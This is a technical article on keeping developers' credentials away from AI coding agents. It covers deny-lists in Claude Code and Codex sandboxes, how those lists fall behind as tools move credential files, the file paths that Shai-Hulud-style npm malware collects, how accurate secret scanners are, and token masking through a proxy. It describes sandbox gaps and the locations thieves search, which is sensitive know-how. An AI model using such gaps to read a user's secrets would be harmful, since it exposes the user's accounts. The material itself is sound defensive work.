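Cleanup commands don't remove every copy of a secret. Claude Code's `claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts, debug logs and saved file versions, but leaves shell snapshots, the scratchpad and heap snapshots. It also can't delete copies from a backup drive. If a live secret has been in any of these places, only revoking it makes every copy useless at once. People often don't do this. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked in public code and were valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

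Denying whole folders is the most direct remedy, but how much this disrupts work depends on what else the folder contains. Blocking `~/.bash_history` or the agents' transcript folders rarely interferes with a build. Blocking `~/.cache` or `~/.npm` forces package managers to download everything again, and the installation fails if the sandbox also blocks the network. Blocking Terraform's state files prevents `terraform plan` from comparing the configuration with the existing infrastructure. Moving the state to a remote server removes the local file, but any command that can log in to that server can still fetch it.

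Project logs are the hardest case because the agent often needs them. If Ana denies `~/shop/logs`, the agent cannot read the error she asked it to fix. She would do better to change the release script so that it leaves the request header out of the logs, then delete the old logs and replace the token.

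## New tools, moved files and the record of maintained lists

A deny-list that covers every live secret on a laptop can later become incomplete, because developers keep releasing tools that save logins in new places and sometimes move the credential files of existing tools. Each gap lasts until someone notices it and updates the list.

### From a release to a rule

Four things have to happen before a rule protects a new credential file:

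1. A tool's developers release a version that saves its login somewhere new.
2. Someone who maintains a deny-list finds out.
3. That person adds an entry and publishes the new list.
4. Users install it.

For Ana, the file is exposed from her first login until her settings include the new rule. It can take years to notice that an entry is missing, because the omission causes no error.

The last step may never happen. A list that Ana pasted from a guide doesn't update automatically, so her settings keep the six entries that Kryvych recommended when she copied it.

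Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives a rough idea of the size of the gap:

average number of unlisted files = new locations per year × average delay in years

If Ana gains six new credential locations a year and the deny-list takes an average of eight months to cover each one, about four of her credential files are unlisted at any time (6 × 8/12 = 4). Cutting the delay to two months would reduce that to one. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that new locations appear at a steady pace and that each eventually gets a rule. But the delay explains how a list can stay incomplete even when a team updates it every month.

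### Three changes and the rules they defeat

Microsoft's command-line tool for Azure used to keep its tokens in `~/.azure/accessTokens.json`. Version 2.30.0, from late 2021, switched to `msal_token_cache.json` in the same folder on Linux and macOS, and to an encrypted file on Windows, so a rule for the old file doesn't cover the new one.

In November 2025, Amazon added the `aws login` command to its command-line tool. The command opens a browser window and then saves temporary credentials in `~/.aws/login/cache`. `~/.aws` already had caches for single sign-on and roles, and the six-entry list doesn't cover this third one either.

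Google released its coding agent, Gemini CLI, in June 2025. It could save a user's Google login in `~/.gemini/oauth_creds.json`, and most machines had no `~/.gemini` folder before then.

| Change | New location | Rule for the old file | Rule for the tool's folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure tool, late 2021 | `~/.azure/msal_token_cache.json` | misses it | covers it |
| `aws login`, November 2025 | `~/.aws/login/cache` | misses it | covers it |
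| Gemini CLI, June 2025 | `~/.gemini/oauth_creds.json` | no old file | covers it, once someone adds the rule |

Kryvych's longer list names the folders `~/.azure/` and `~/.aws/`, so it would have handled the first two changes without an edit. This is another reason to list folders instead of files, but it doesn't help with the third change. Before Google chose the name `~/.gemini`, the only way to cover it was to block every hidden folder in the home directory.

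An upgrade that moves a credentials file may also leave the old one in place, and the old file may still hold a working token for a while. If a maintainer replaces the old path with the new one instead of listing both, the deny-list may no longer block the old file.

### What thieves look for

Credential thieves, like people who write deny-lists, need to know where tools keep their secrets. Some of their lists are public. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP published the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through npm packages, much like the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack of 2025.

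According to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), the published code contains lists of more than 100 sensitive file paths, with a separate list for each operating system. The lists cover cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes and Docker settings, package registry logins, shell histories, cryptocurrency wallets and messaging apps. The May version also looked for AI tool files, such as `.claude.json` and the MCP settings of Amazon's coding tool Kiro.

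A new wave began on August 4, 2026. GitGuardian (2026) compared the two versions and counted the hard-coded locations in each:

| Platform | May 2026 | August 2026 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 | 201 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 | 38 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 | 41 |
| Total | 189 | 469 | 280 |

The total rose about 2.5-fold in three months, but this does not show that the number of credential files in the world grew as much.

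Windows and macOS account for 79 of the 280 new entries, and most of the files behind those entries were not new. GitGuardian explains that the additions mostly bring the lists for these two platforms closer to what the malware already collected on Linux.

The Linux figure may include repeated entries, because the August version searches the home directories of all users, including administrators, while the May version searched only the current user's. The same AWS file can now be listed under both `/home` and `/root`, for example. GitGuardian gives no breakdown, but repeating all 89 original entries for other users and again for the administrator would account for 178 of the 201 additions. The actual number of repeats is probably lower, because some of the original paths are outside any home directory.

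Deny-list entries for other users' files add little protection on a normal laptop, because commands that run as Ana usually can't read those files. The entries matter more in development containers, where commands often run as the administrator.

The rest of the growth is more worrying for someone who maintains a deny-list. GitGuardian names these groups of software among the new targets:

- AI agents: Cursor, OpenClaw, OpenAI Codex, OpenCode, Gemini and Hermes
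- build and deployment systems: ArgoCD, Jenkins and CircleCI
- cloud services: Hetzner, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud
- cryptocurrency software: Foundry, Brownie, Solana and Electrum

Several of the agents are recent, so a developer's machine may now contain files that didn't exist before. But Jenkins is more than ten years old, so its addition more likely shows the malware's developers catching up on existing software. Datadog Security Labs had already found Electrum in the May version, so the August entry could be another location for the same wallet.

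Thieves' lists also go out of date. The paths that Datadog Security Labs found include `~/.azure/accessTokens.json`, which Microsoft's tool had stopped using more than four years earlier. The thieves may have wanted leftovers from old installations or copied an old list. A stale entry does them no harm, but a defender whose deny-list omits a path can lose the credential stored there.

The 469 locations are the ones that one group of thieves knew by August. The count is a poor estimate of S on any particular machine, partly because one entry can be a pattern such as `**/.env` that matches dozens of files, and partly because most developers use only a few of the programs. The increase does show how fast attackers can widen a search once they decide to.

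GitGuardian dates the attack's first infected package to 9:35 a.m. UTC on August 4 and the last known one to 12:27 a.m. the next day, just under 15 hours later. More than 800 packages were reportedly affected in that time. No maintainer could have read about the new targets, edited a list and delivered it to users before the wave ended, so only entries already in place could help.

Besides a deny-list, npm's default settings might have blocked this malware. It started through an npm script that runs before installation, and GitGuardian notes that npm has turned such scripts off by default since version 12.

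### Codex's ten folders on Windows

Codex's Windows sandbox has a small built-in list written by its vendor, OpenAI. OpenAI's developers added the ten folders on it, including `.ssh`, `.config` and `.npm`, on February 26, 2026, in response to the OpenSSH complaint about readable keys. That complaint explains the `.ssh` entry, but the description of the change gives no separate reason for the other nine.

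Before the change, Codex gave its sandbox accounts read access to the user's whole profile folder, such as `C:\Users\ana`. Afterward, according to the code OpenAI published, Codex lists the items directly inside that folder and grants access to each one except those with one of the ten excluded names. The comparison ignores capitalization, so `.AWS` counts as `.aws`. Everything else stays readable, and the developers' test checks this for a file called `.gitconfig`.

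The entry for npm, `.npm`, does not cover the file that normally holds login tokens. On Linux and macOS, `.npm` is the folder where npm keeps downloaded packages and logs, while registry tokens are normally in `.npmrc`, a separate file next to it. The code compares whole names, so excluding `.npm` has no effect on `.npmrc`. On Windows, the entry doesn't cover npm's downloads either, because npm keeps them under `AppData` by default.

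`AppData` itself is not among the ten either, although many Windows programs, including Google Cloud's tool, store their settings there. The list seems designed for a Linux home directory.

In the February code, if Codex couldn't list the contents of the profile folder, it also granted access to the whole folder, including the ten exclusions. A test confirms that this was deliberate, probably so that Codex would keep working after a failed listing.

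Two changes in April restricted access further. The first stopped Codex from granting access to the profile folder itself, which should also have closed the fallback. The second dealt with SSH keys outside `.ssh`. *Filter Windows sandbox roots from SSH config dependencies*, by efrazer-oai, explains that a user's SSH settings can point to a key such as `~/.keys/devbox`, and that the fixed list did not include `.keys`.

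Codex's developers solved this by having Codex read the user's SSH settings rather than by adding `.keys` to the list. Codex now collects the paths of keys, certificates and related files from those settings and any other settings files they include. It then finds the top-level item in the profile folder that contains each path and withholds that item from the sandbox. It still excludes the ten fixed folders.

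This kind of lookup could have helped Ben, whose environment variables moved most of his credentials out of their default locations. It updates whenever the user edits the SSH settings, so nobody has to publish a new list. But it can withhold too much. If Ana's settings point to a key in `Documents\keys`, the description implies that Codex would withhold all of `Documents`. And if she passes a key to SSH on the command line instead, Codex won't find it because its path isn't in her settings.

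The same method could work for AWS, Kubernetes and Docker, but each tool has its own settings format and rules for which file takes precedence. OpenAI would then have to maintain small programs that read other companies' settings, and those formats change too.

The stated purpose of the ten folders was compatibility, so it would be unfair to call them a failed security feature. Still, a developer who saw them in the code could easily conclude that Codex on Windows protects npm and Google Cloud logins by default, although the February version protected neither.

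### Firejail: late entries and reversals

Deny-lists for ordinary programs are much older than coding agents, and some have public histories. Firejail, an open-source sandbox for Linux desktop programs, uses settings files called profiles, typically one per program. Most profiles include a shared deny-list, `disable-common.inc`. A companion file, `disable-programs.inc`, lists the private folders of individual programs, so a sandboxed music player can't read the mail program's files. As with the agents' deny-lists, everything else in the home directory stays readable unless a profile restricts it.

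Firejail's maintainers have had to follow other people's software for years. Firejail's log records these additions, among others:

- The mail program msmtp gained a second location for its settings, which can include a password, in version 1.8.6. The list had only the first.
- After version 0.7.0 of the editor Neovim, its developers moved swap files, backups and undo history, all of which can hold copies of secrets, from the XDG data folder to the state folder.
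- Version 253 of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, brought several new places for credentials, such as `/etc/credstore`.
- In January 2021, a contributor added missing paths for OpenSSH, which was already more than twenty years old.

A contributor added a new data folder for the file-sharing program qBittorrent to Firejail's *disable-programs.inc* in February 2022, according to the file's log. The change didn't involve credentials, but lists of credential paths need the same kind of update.

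Patterns didn't catch every file. Firejail blocks `~/.*_history`, which covers the histories of Bash and many other programs. The mail program Mutt's history file is `~/.mutthistory`, without an underscore, so it needed its own entry.

AppArmor, a security system in the Linux kernel, comes with shared rule files that profiles can include. Two of them, `private-files` and `private-files-strict`, deny access to personal data. In November 2018, Strandboge (2018) proposed adding `~/.aws` to `private-files-strict` and the email client Mutt's files to `private-files`. Amazon had released version 1.0 of its command-line tool, which can store credentials in `~/.aws`, in 2013.

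| Location or tool | Available since | Reached the list | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.aws` | 2013 | AppArmor, proposed November 2018 | about 5 years |
| msmtp's second settings file | 2019 | Firejail, after August 2023 | about 4 years |
| GitHub's `gh` | version 1.0, September 2020 | Firejail profile, March 2024 | 3½ years |
| systemd's credential folders | February 2023 | Firejail, when Arch Linux packaged the release | short |

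The date for `gh` is when a new profile for the tool appears in Firejail's log for the folder that holds the shared lists. An earlier entry could already have covered the tool's token. These examples were also chosen because they were added late, so they don't show the average delay.

The systemd entry went in quickly because a contributor noticed the update in Arch Linux and checked which files were new. Volunteers tend to notice changes in software they run themselves. For system files, they can also use the package manager to list what a package installs. One Firejail commit lists the files in `/etc` that belong to the sudo package and adds the missing ones. That method doesn't work for most credential files, because a tool creates them when the user logs in and the package manager has no record of them.

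Much of the maintainers' work is undoing entries. In August 2023 they disabled all SSH utilities in the common list, then partly reversed this and blocked only the files the SSH server needs. After they blocked `fakeroot`, a helper program for building packages, they had to warn that this could break build tools. Another entry caused wrong font sizes for users of the LXQt desktop until the maintainers allowed the desktop's settings folder again.

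The font complaint and the report that led to the missing sudo paths both came from users, but only the first kind of report comes from people who see something wrong on their screens.

Keeping two lists has made maintenance harder. The msmtp entry was in both files, so the contributor who fixed it had to add the new path to both. At one point the paths for the GNOME Boxes virtual machine program were split between the two. If a contributor updates only one copy of an entry, whether a program can read the file may depend on which list its profile includes.

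### Chrome's list and why it could stay short

Google Chrome uses a deny-list to limit which folders web pages can access. A page can ask the user to choose a file or folder for it to work with, such as a project to open in an online editor. In July 2019, *Restrict access to sensitive directories* (Kruisselbrink, 2019) made Chrome ask the user to choose again if the selection was a sensitive folder or contained one.

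An early version of the list, in code from Chromium (2019), the open-source project behind Chrome, has 23 entries across all platforms. The list in Chromium 138, from mid-2025, has 37. Kleinschmidt reproduces the later list in *chore*, an update to Electron, a desktop-app framework that uses Chrome's code.

Five of the 14 extra entries loosen the rules. On a Mac, for example, they let users choose files in iCloud or Google Drive even though the surrounding `Library` folder is blocked. Most of the others protect applications and system files, such as `/etc` and `/boot` on Linux. One late addition, Chromium's *Block Access to Application Bundle Path*, stops web pages from opening files inside the browser's own application package on macOS.

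The part of Chrome's blocklist that covers credentials has barely changed in six years. Chrome blocked `~/.ssh`, `~/.gnupg` and, on Linux, `~/.config` in 2019, and still did in version 138. Neither version has an entry for `~/.aws`, `~/.kube` or `~/.docker`. The 2019 code contains a reminder to consider users who have moved `~/.config` with `XDG_CONFIG_HOME`. The reminder was still there in version 138, with a new bug number.

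Google can live with such a short list because a web page starts with no access to the disk at all. The user has to choose something first, and the list only catches bad choices. If somebody picks `~/.aws` by mistake, Chrome fails to object, but a page can't go and look for that folder on its own. (The symbolic-link defect of 2022 was serious because it broke exactly this limit.)

Claude Code and Codex use their deny-lists in the opposite situation, where the sandboxed command can already read the disk and nobody chooses each file. Firejail is therefore the better comparison for a coding agent, and its log regularly shows late additions to its deny-list.

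### When the target stands still

Upkeep of a deny-list can end. Roy kept a record of one deny-list for five weeks while running a coding agent on a flow solver. He wanted to keep the agent away from two fixed paths, a folder and a single file, and his list didn't name credential locations. Each rule paired one of the paths with one command that could read it, such as `cat` or `base64`, and the agent program refused any request that matched.

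| Version | Rules | Distinct command names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 14 | 10 | – |
| first revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The number of new names fell with each revision until there were none. The fourth revision still added 30 rules, because Roy found fifteen commands that the list blocked for the folder but not for the file. The script that generated the rules had a separate list of commands for each path, and nothing checked that the two lists matched. He now generates all the rules from one inventory. Firejail's maintainers could presumably have avoided some of their double entries the same way.

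A list can apparently stabilize when its target doesn't change. The two paths never moved, and a Linux machine has a limited number of common programs for reading files. But other people keep adding new credential locations, so a curve that flattens one month may rise again when Ana's team adopts a new cloud service.

The zero may mean that the list had become complete, or only that its author had run out of ideas. Roy's separate check of fifteen read routes suggests the second, since the permission rules covered just three of them. The evidence is also limited to one author and one project over five weeks. Rare changes alone don't show that a list of credential paths is complete, because a list also stops changing when its maintainer abandons it.

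### Who should keep the list

Vendors are the obvious candidates to maintain a deny-list. OpenAI or Anthropic could add an entry for a new tool and send it to every user with the next update, including users who would be slow to add it themselves. But a vendor's entries have to suit everyone, and blocking `~/.ssh` or `~/.aws` by default would break git or AWS commands for many people. Firejail's reversal on SSH utilities is a mild example of what such breakage leads to. A vendor that wants few complaints will therefore prefer a short list, which users may assume is complete.

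Vendors also have to cover more than shell commands. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that developers of agent programs have to make, each with a rule to test. Its rule on credentials is that login locations should be hidden from every tool. This is demanding because it applies to the program's built-in file tools as well as commands in the sandbox.

Joshi's own agent program, Crewroom, fails this rule, and the paper lists the problem as open. Joshi assessed Crewroom without a second rater, and it failed 14 of the 30 checks. This result covers one program and doesn't show how Claude Code or Codex would score. But it suggests that even a developer who has written down the requirement to hide credentials may not yet meet it.

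Under a related rule in the paper, a sandbox should deny renaming a protected item or any folder above it. Otherwise a rename could move a file to a path that isn't on the deny-list, even if no tool's developers had changed where the file is stored.

An employer knows which tools it has approved, so it can add a rule for a new deployment tool before anyone installs it. The volunteers behind Firejail couldn't do that for other people's software. Claude Code and Codex both let administrators distribute settings, so employees don't have to copy anything. But the employer's list can miss software that employees install on their own. The employer may also consider too few kinds of machine, like the company that tested its list on Clara's Mac and gave it to Ben.

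Only Ana can see her whole disk, and she knows when she has logged in to something. Some tools also print the location of the stored credential. When Docker has no keyring to use, for instance, `docker login` warns that it has stored the password unencrypted and prints the path. She could cut the delay to a minute by copying that path into her deny-list straight away, but she'd have to do this every time, usually in the middle of another task, and many tools print nothing.

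The vendor, the employer and the user can all contribute to the deny-list, because Claude Code merges lists from different sources. The vendor could sensibly cover stores that almost everyone has, while the employer covers approved tools and the user adds anything unusual. Overlap does no harm, but each may assume that one of the others has covered a new tool.

A tool's developers are the first to know where it stores credentials, but they have no standard way to tell anyone. For caches, there is a convention that a file named `CACHEDIR.TAG` marks a folder that backup programs can skip. Agent programs could look for a similar marker in folders that hold credentials. It would help only with tools that adopted it, and not with their older versions.

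### The case for a short list anyway

A list that is always a little out of date can still be useful, because the best-known credential stores are few and tend to stay where they are. Chrome's entries for `.ssh` and `.gnupg` still point to the right folders for most people after six years.

Attackers look in the same places. Five of the six entries in Kryvych's settings, all except GnuPG, correspond to something in Datadog Security Labs' summary of what the May malware collected. Malware with hard-coded paths would fail at those paths but would continue through the rest of its list. Maintainers can also use such summaries as a free checklist, since what real thieves search for is probably a better guide than one person's memory.

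Most of these entries cause little inconvenience on a machine where the agent doesn't need the login. A rule for a tool that Ana doesn't use blocks nothing, and it is already in place if she installs the tool later. For tools that the agent does need, a rule can interfere with its work, and Ana may reasonably decide to leave one login readable and limit its permissions at the service.

A list of well-known stores can also do better than its coverage suggests, because some secrets matter more than others. Suppose Ana has 20 files with live secrets. Five are in well-known places and give access to production systems, so she gives each a weight of 10. The other 15 hold minor tokens, and she gives each a weight of 1. A list that blocks only the first five covers 25% of the files but about 77% of the total weight (50 out of 65). The weights are Ana's guesses, and the result depends heavily on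 them. If one of the minor tokens has administrator rights she has forgotten about, 77% is too high.

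## Finding secrets by pattern or content instead of by known path

A deny-list would not have to keep up with where every tool stores its secrets if the agent program could recognize a secret in any folder. The program can match file names against patterns such as `**/*.env`, or a scanner can search file contents for text that looks like a key. Both methods can find secrets in places nobody listed, but they also miss some secrets and block harmless files.

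### Guessing from the file name

OpenAI uses `**/*.env` as its sample deny pattern. Two other obvious candidates are `**/*.pem`, for key files, and `**/*credentials*`. Suppose Ana denies all three in a project with these ten files:

| File | Live secret? | Matching pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | yes | `**/*.env` | hit |
| `.env.local` | yes | none | miss |
| `env.production` | yes | none | miss |
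| `config/example.env` | no, a template | `**/*.env` | false alarm |
| `deploy/prod-server.pem` | yes | `**/*.pem` | hit |
| `deploy/server.key` | yes | none | miss |
| `certs/company-ca.pem` | no, a public certificate | `**/*.pem` | false alarm |
| `gcp-credentials.json` | yes | `**/*credentials*` | hit |
| `shop-prod.json` | yes | none | miss |
| `src/credentials.py` | no, source code | `**/*credentials*` | false alarm |

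The patterns block six files, three of which contain live secrets. Precision, the share of blocked files that contain live secrets, is therefore 50%. Recall, the share of files with live secrets that the patterns block, is three out of seven, or 43%. Recall is the same as coverage, measured for one project.

False alarms block files that programs or the agent need. PEM is a text format for both private keys and public certificates, so the extension doesn't show which a file contains. If the sandbox blocks `company-ca.pem`, programs that use it to verify the company's servers can't connect to them. If it blocks `credentials.py`, the agent can't fix a bug in the login code there.

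Ana could widen the patterns to catch the files they missed. `**/.env*` would cover `.env.local`, but it would also block `.env.example`, the usual template that lists which settings a project needs. `**/*env*` would cover `env.production` too, but it also matches `venv`, a common name for the folder that holds a Python project's installed packages, so the tests would probably stop running.

Joshi separates secrets that a program can recognize by location, such as cloud logins in fixed folders, from secrets it can recognize only by filename. The second group is harder to handle because files with those names are also ordinary project files. A project's tests may need its `.env`, for instance, and Joshi treats blocking it as a tradeoff. The pattern `**/*.env` also misses backup copies such as `.env.bak` and `.env~`. Joshi recommends testing the rules against at least 50 filename variants and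 a set of everyday tasks that they must not break.

### How a scanner recognizes a key

Secret scanners read the contents of files. Two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, search for known token formats, and such scanners can combine up to three tests.

1. The scanner looks for known formats. A key for the email service SendGrid, for example, starts with `SG.` and continues with a block of 22 characters and another of 43. A regular expression can describe that exactly.
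2. It looks for strings that seem random, because services generate most keys at random.
3. It sends a suspected key to the service that issued it and checks whether the service accepts it.

The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string taken up by one character, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. A random 40-character key drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols scores about 4.8. The variable name `customer_address` scores 3.3, so a threshold of 4 would separate the two. But the password `sunflower7` also scores 3.3, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the variable name.

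Randomness still helps identify secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code written by language models, trained a classifier to tell real secrets from placeholders, and its two strongest features were entropy and the frequency of digits. But the 100,000 training samples were synthetic, so the result partly reflects the rules that generated them. *Argus* (2025) attributes many of the false alarms from open-source scanners to missing context, since the tools can't recognize a readable placeholder or check how other files use a value.

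Only the third test can show that a secret is live. A rejected key may be dead, or it may belong to a database that accepts connections only from the company's network.

### From findings to rules for one machine

Scanner output contains most of the information needed to write a deny rule. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* describes the records TruffleHog produced on machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2.0. Each record lists the file's path, the line, the detector that matched and whether the service accepted the secret.

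Ana could scan her home directory, turn the path of each confirmed secret into a deny rule and check the rest by hand. Scanning addresses the main weakness of a handwritten list, whose author knows which files the rules block but not which files hold secrets. In the earlier example, her npm token had spread to eight files. A scan could find the copies in the release log and VS Code's history, whatever those files are called. It would find the copy on the backup drive only if she included that drive.

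A deny rule is not always the right response to a finding. If someone has written a key directly into `src/payments.py`, blocking the file prevents the agent from working on the payment code, so Ana would do better to move the key elsewhere and replace it. Deny rules for individual files also work poorly for logs, because many programs start a new file each day and a rule for Monday's log doesn't cover Tuesday's.

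### How accurate the scanners are

Two tests from September 2026 give very different figures.

| Scanner | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Mishra, generated credentials | 100% | 80–90% |
| TruffleHog | Mishra, generated credentials | 100% | 60% |
| Mishra's own scanner | Mishra, generated credentials | 96% | 100% |
| TruffleHog with six added rules | Gorijala and colleagues, web applications | 89.9% | 36.6% |
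| SecretFinder with six added rules | Gorijala and colleagues, web applications | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| SecretSifter | Gorijala and colleagues, web applications | 86.3% | 77.8% |

*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners on 400 generated credentials of ten types, mixed with 700 harmless samples. Each scanner found either all the credentials of a type or none, so the 400 credentials amount to only ten observations. None of the differences in recall was statistically significant, and Mishra declines to rank the scanners.

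TruffleHog's 60% is a lower bound. Mishra ran it without the validity check and put each credential in its own file, but TruffleHog reports an AWS access key only if the matching secret key is also present. In a separate comparison, TruffleHog detected 67% of credentials when they were alone and 83% when they were in a realistic settings file.

Mishra also found that Gitleaks 8.21.2 missed six of the nine key types it otherwise detected when a comma, a closing parenthesis or an ampersand came straight after the key. This rarely matters in a `.env` file, where a key usually ends the line, but it matters more in logs, because an ampersand often follows a key in a URL. Mishra's own scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, which would be one in 64 if the last character is random.

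Mishra's scanner was the only one to raise false alarms on the generated samples (17), but it raised the fewest on three outside open-source projects, with 10 compared to 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala et al., 2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from the JavaScript of 113 web applications, all from one organization. SecretSifter ranked first, but Gorijala wrote it. On a subset of 129 credentials, TruffleHog found 7.0% with its standard rules and 49.6% after the researchers added six rules for the most common formats in that data. A scanner without rules for the services a company uses can miss most of the keys for those services.

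SecretFinder reported 1,402 strings that were not credentials, many of them build fingerprints and internal identifiers that look like keys. Ana's disk also has many such strings in the packages that npm installs. Even people can disagree about what counts as a credential. A related benchmark in *SecretSifter* (2026) started with 206 candidates, and reviewers later decided that eight were not credentials.

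Older work reports higher scores. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) cites a system that combines regular expressions with a language model and reached an F1 score of about 0.985 on source code. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. But *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found that duplicates in SecretBench, a 2023 dataset, can significantly inflate the reported performance of AI-based detectors, because the same example may appear in both the training and test data. Scores based on SecretBench are best treated as provisional until someone repeats the tests without the duplicates.

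### From 8.3 million findings to 33,185 secrets

Neither test covered developers' home directories. The Shai-Hulud 2.0 files come closer, although many of the infected machines were build servers. According to Judd and Nahorney (2025), in *Stories from the SOC*, the malware first read well-known credential paths, then downloaded TruffleHog and scanned the whole home directory for secrets kept elsewhere. GitGuardian worked through the results:

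| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| occurrences reported by the malware's scanner | 8.3 million |
| unique strings among them | 339,000 |
| unique secrets after GitGuardian's reprocessing | 33,185 |
| secrets still valid when GitGuardian checked | 3,760 |

The first reduction only removes repeats. The second removes strings that GitGuardian's software did not identify as secrets. The 33,185 also include secrets from a separate scan of the environment variables the malware had saved, so fewer than one in ten of the original strings can remain. The rest were not necessarily all false alarms, because the software may have failed to recognize some real passwords.

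Many of the false alarms looked like logins for Box, a file-storage service, and came from a JavaScript package included with the malware.

Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* counted up to 400,000 unique strings in a larger set of more than 30,000 repositories, and about 2.5% of them, roughly 10,000, were verified secrets. Wiz attributes the low share to the malware not using an option that would have limited its output to verified secrets. The 10,000 figure does not necessarily contradict GitGuardian's 3,760, since the two companies examined different sets of files.

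A thief can tolerate this many false alarms and sort the strings later. They are a bigger problem for Ana, because each one she turns into a rule blocks a harmless file. The malware's scanner produced about 400 findings per repository on average, so she would have a lot to review even though several findings can share a file. If she kept only the verified findings, her list would be short and reliable, but it would omit every secret the scanner couldn't test.

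### What a scan cannot see

A scanner can't read the passwords inside an encrypted vault. This is harmless while the vault stays locked, but some programs store the key next to the encrypted data. Gorijala and colleagues' benchmark includes 37 blocks of encrypted settings from web applications that shipped with the decryption key. A rule can recognize such a block by its standard opening characters, but the match doesn't reveal what the block contains. A scanner can also miss secrets in databases if it skips binary files, and in compressed backups if it doesn't unpack archives.

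Passwords that people make up have no fixed format to match. Mishra's scanner falls back on looking for random-looking strings, but only those in quotation marks and at least 20 characters long, so a password like `sunflower7` is too short. A rule could instead look for the word "password" nearby, but it would also flag much of the code that handles passwords.

A scan also misses secrets written to disk after it runs. If Ana scans on Monday night and logs in to a new service on Tuesday morning, no deny rule covers the new token until the next scan. Scanning more often shortens the gap but takes time on a large disk, and each validity check sends a live key over the network.

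The scanner has to read everything, including the files the agent must not see, so Ana has to run it outside the sandbox and trust it with all her secrets. If she ran it inside, the sandbox would hide the files she had already denied, and the scanner would report no secrets in them. A script that rebuilt the deny-list from those results would then drop the rules for those files.

The scanner's report needs protection too. If it contains the secrets in full, as the malware's output did, it puts them all in one new file. Ana should configure the scanner to leave the values out, and still deny the agent access to the report because it shows where the secrets are. Asking the agent to run the scan would be worse, since the output would go to the model and into the transcript.

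### Letting a command use a key it cannot see

For credential files that the agent's tools still need, Claude Code has a feature called masking. The sandboxed command sees a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox (a program that relays its network traffic) inserts the real value. On Ana's Linux laptop, it works like this for the GitHub token in `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`:

1. Ana names the file in her settings, with a pattern that marks which part of it is the token and the host that may receive it, `api.github.com`.
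2. When the agent runs `gh`, the tool reads a copy of the file in which a placeholder replaces the token.
3. `gh` sends its request with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real token and passes the request on to GitHub.

With masking, the command never receives the token, so it can't print the token to a log or transcript. This prevents some new copies, which a deny rule could prevent only by making the tool unusable. Masking also works for environment variables.

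The proxy has to decrypt the request to replace the placeholder, and Ana must turn on an experimental setting to allow that. If she forgets, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, but nothing leaks. She needs to take more care when choosing hosts for the token, because if she names none, the proxy inserts the token in requests to every domain her sandbox allows, including ones that don't need it.

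Some connections don't work with masking. AWS requests carry a signature computed from the secret key, so the proxy has to re-sign them, which it can't do for streaming uploads. Most database drivers don't use the proxy and can't connect from inside the sandbox.

Masking doesn't help Ana find secrets, because she still has to list each file. If she enters a folder or a glob pattern, Claude Code blocks it instead of masking it. It does the same with files over 8 MiB and files that aren't UTF-8 text. On macOS, masking a file blocks it, so `gh` couldn't use the token there.

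By default, if Ana's pattern finds nothing in the file, Claude Code on Linux skips the entry and leaves the real file readable. Anthropic chose this default for files that may legitimately contain no credential. But if an update to `gh` changed the layout of `hosts.yml`, the pattern could stop matching and leave the token exposed. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` makes Claude Code block the file instead, and Ana will notice when `gh` fails.

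## Denying the home directory and listing exceptions

A developer can deny the whole home directory and reopen only the folders the work needs, instead of naming each credential file. This creates an allow-list inside the home directory and leaves a deny-list everywhere else. Tools save most of their logins under home, so one rule covers stores that no published list includes, even those of future tools. System folders such as `/usr`, where builds find many of their compilers and shared libraries, stay readable.

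### The case for refusing by default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic argument for this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of the paper's design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

They start from the fact that people make mistakes when they write rules. If someone forgets a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request, and whoever made the request soon complains. A forgotten exclusion makes the system grant a request it should have refused, which nobody may notice in normal use.

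Suppose Ana starts a Rust project. Cargo, Rust's package manager, keeps downloaded packages and a registry token under `~/.cargo`. With the home directory denied, the first build fails because Cargo can't reach the packages, and Ana has to decide what to reopen.

The failure isn't always easy to recognize. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a security guide for an agent framework from the Apache Software Foundation, a blocked command on macOS usually gets the error "Operation not permitted", but on Linux it gets "No such file or directory", as if the file didn't exist. Some programs then carry on with default settings instead of stopping. Git, for example, would ignore the preferences in Ana's `~/.gitconfig`. An omission can therefore go unnoticed under this approach too, though the result is a lost preference rather than an exposed key.

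### Two ways to do it in Claude Code

The older way is to block the home directory with `denyRead` for `~/` in the project's settings file and allow the project folder with `allowRead` for `.`. These rules cover only sandboxed commands, so Ana needs something else to stop the Read tool from opening `~/.aws/credentials`.

The newer way is a single setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, which covers versions up to 2.1.285, the setting stops sandboxed commands from reading the home directory, mounted volumes and other folders that hold users' files. The working directories and some other paths that Anthropic lists stay readable.

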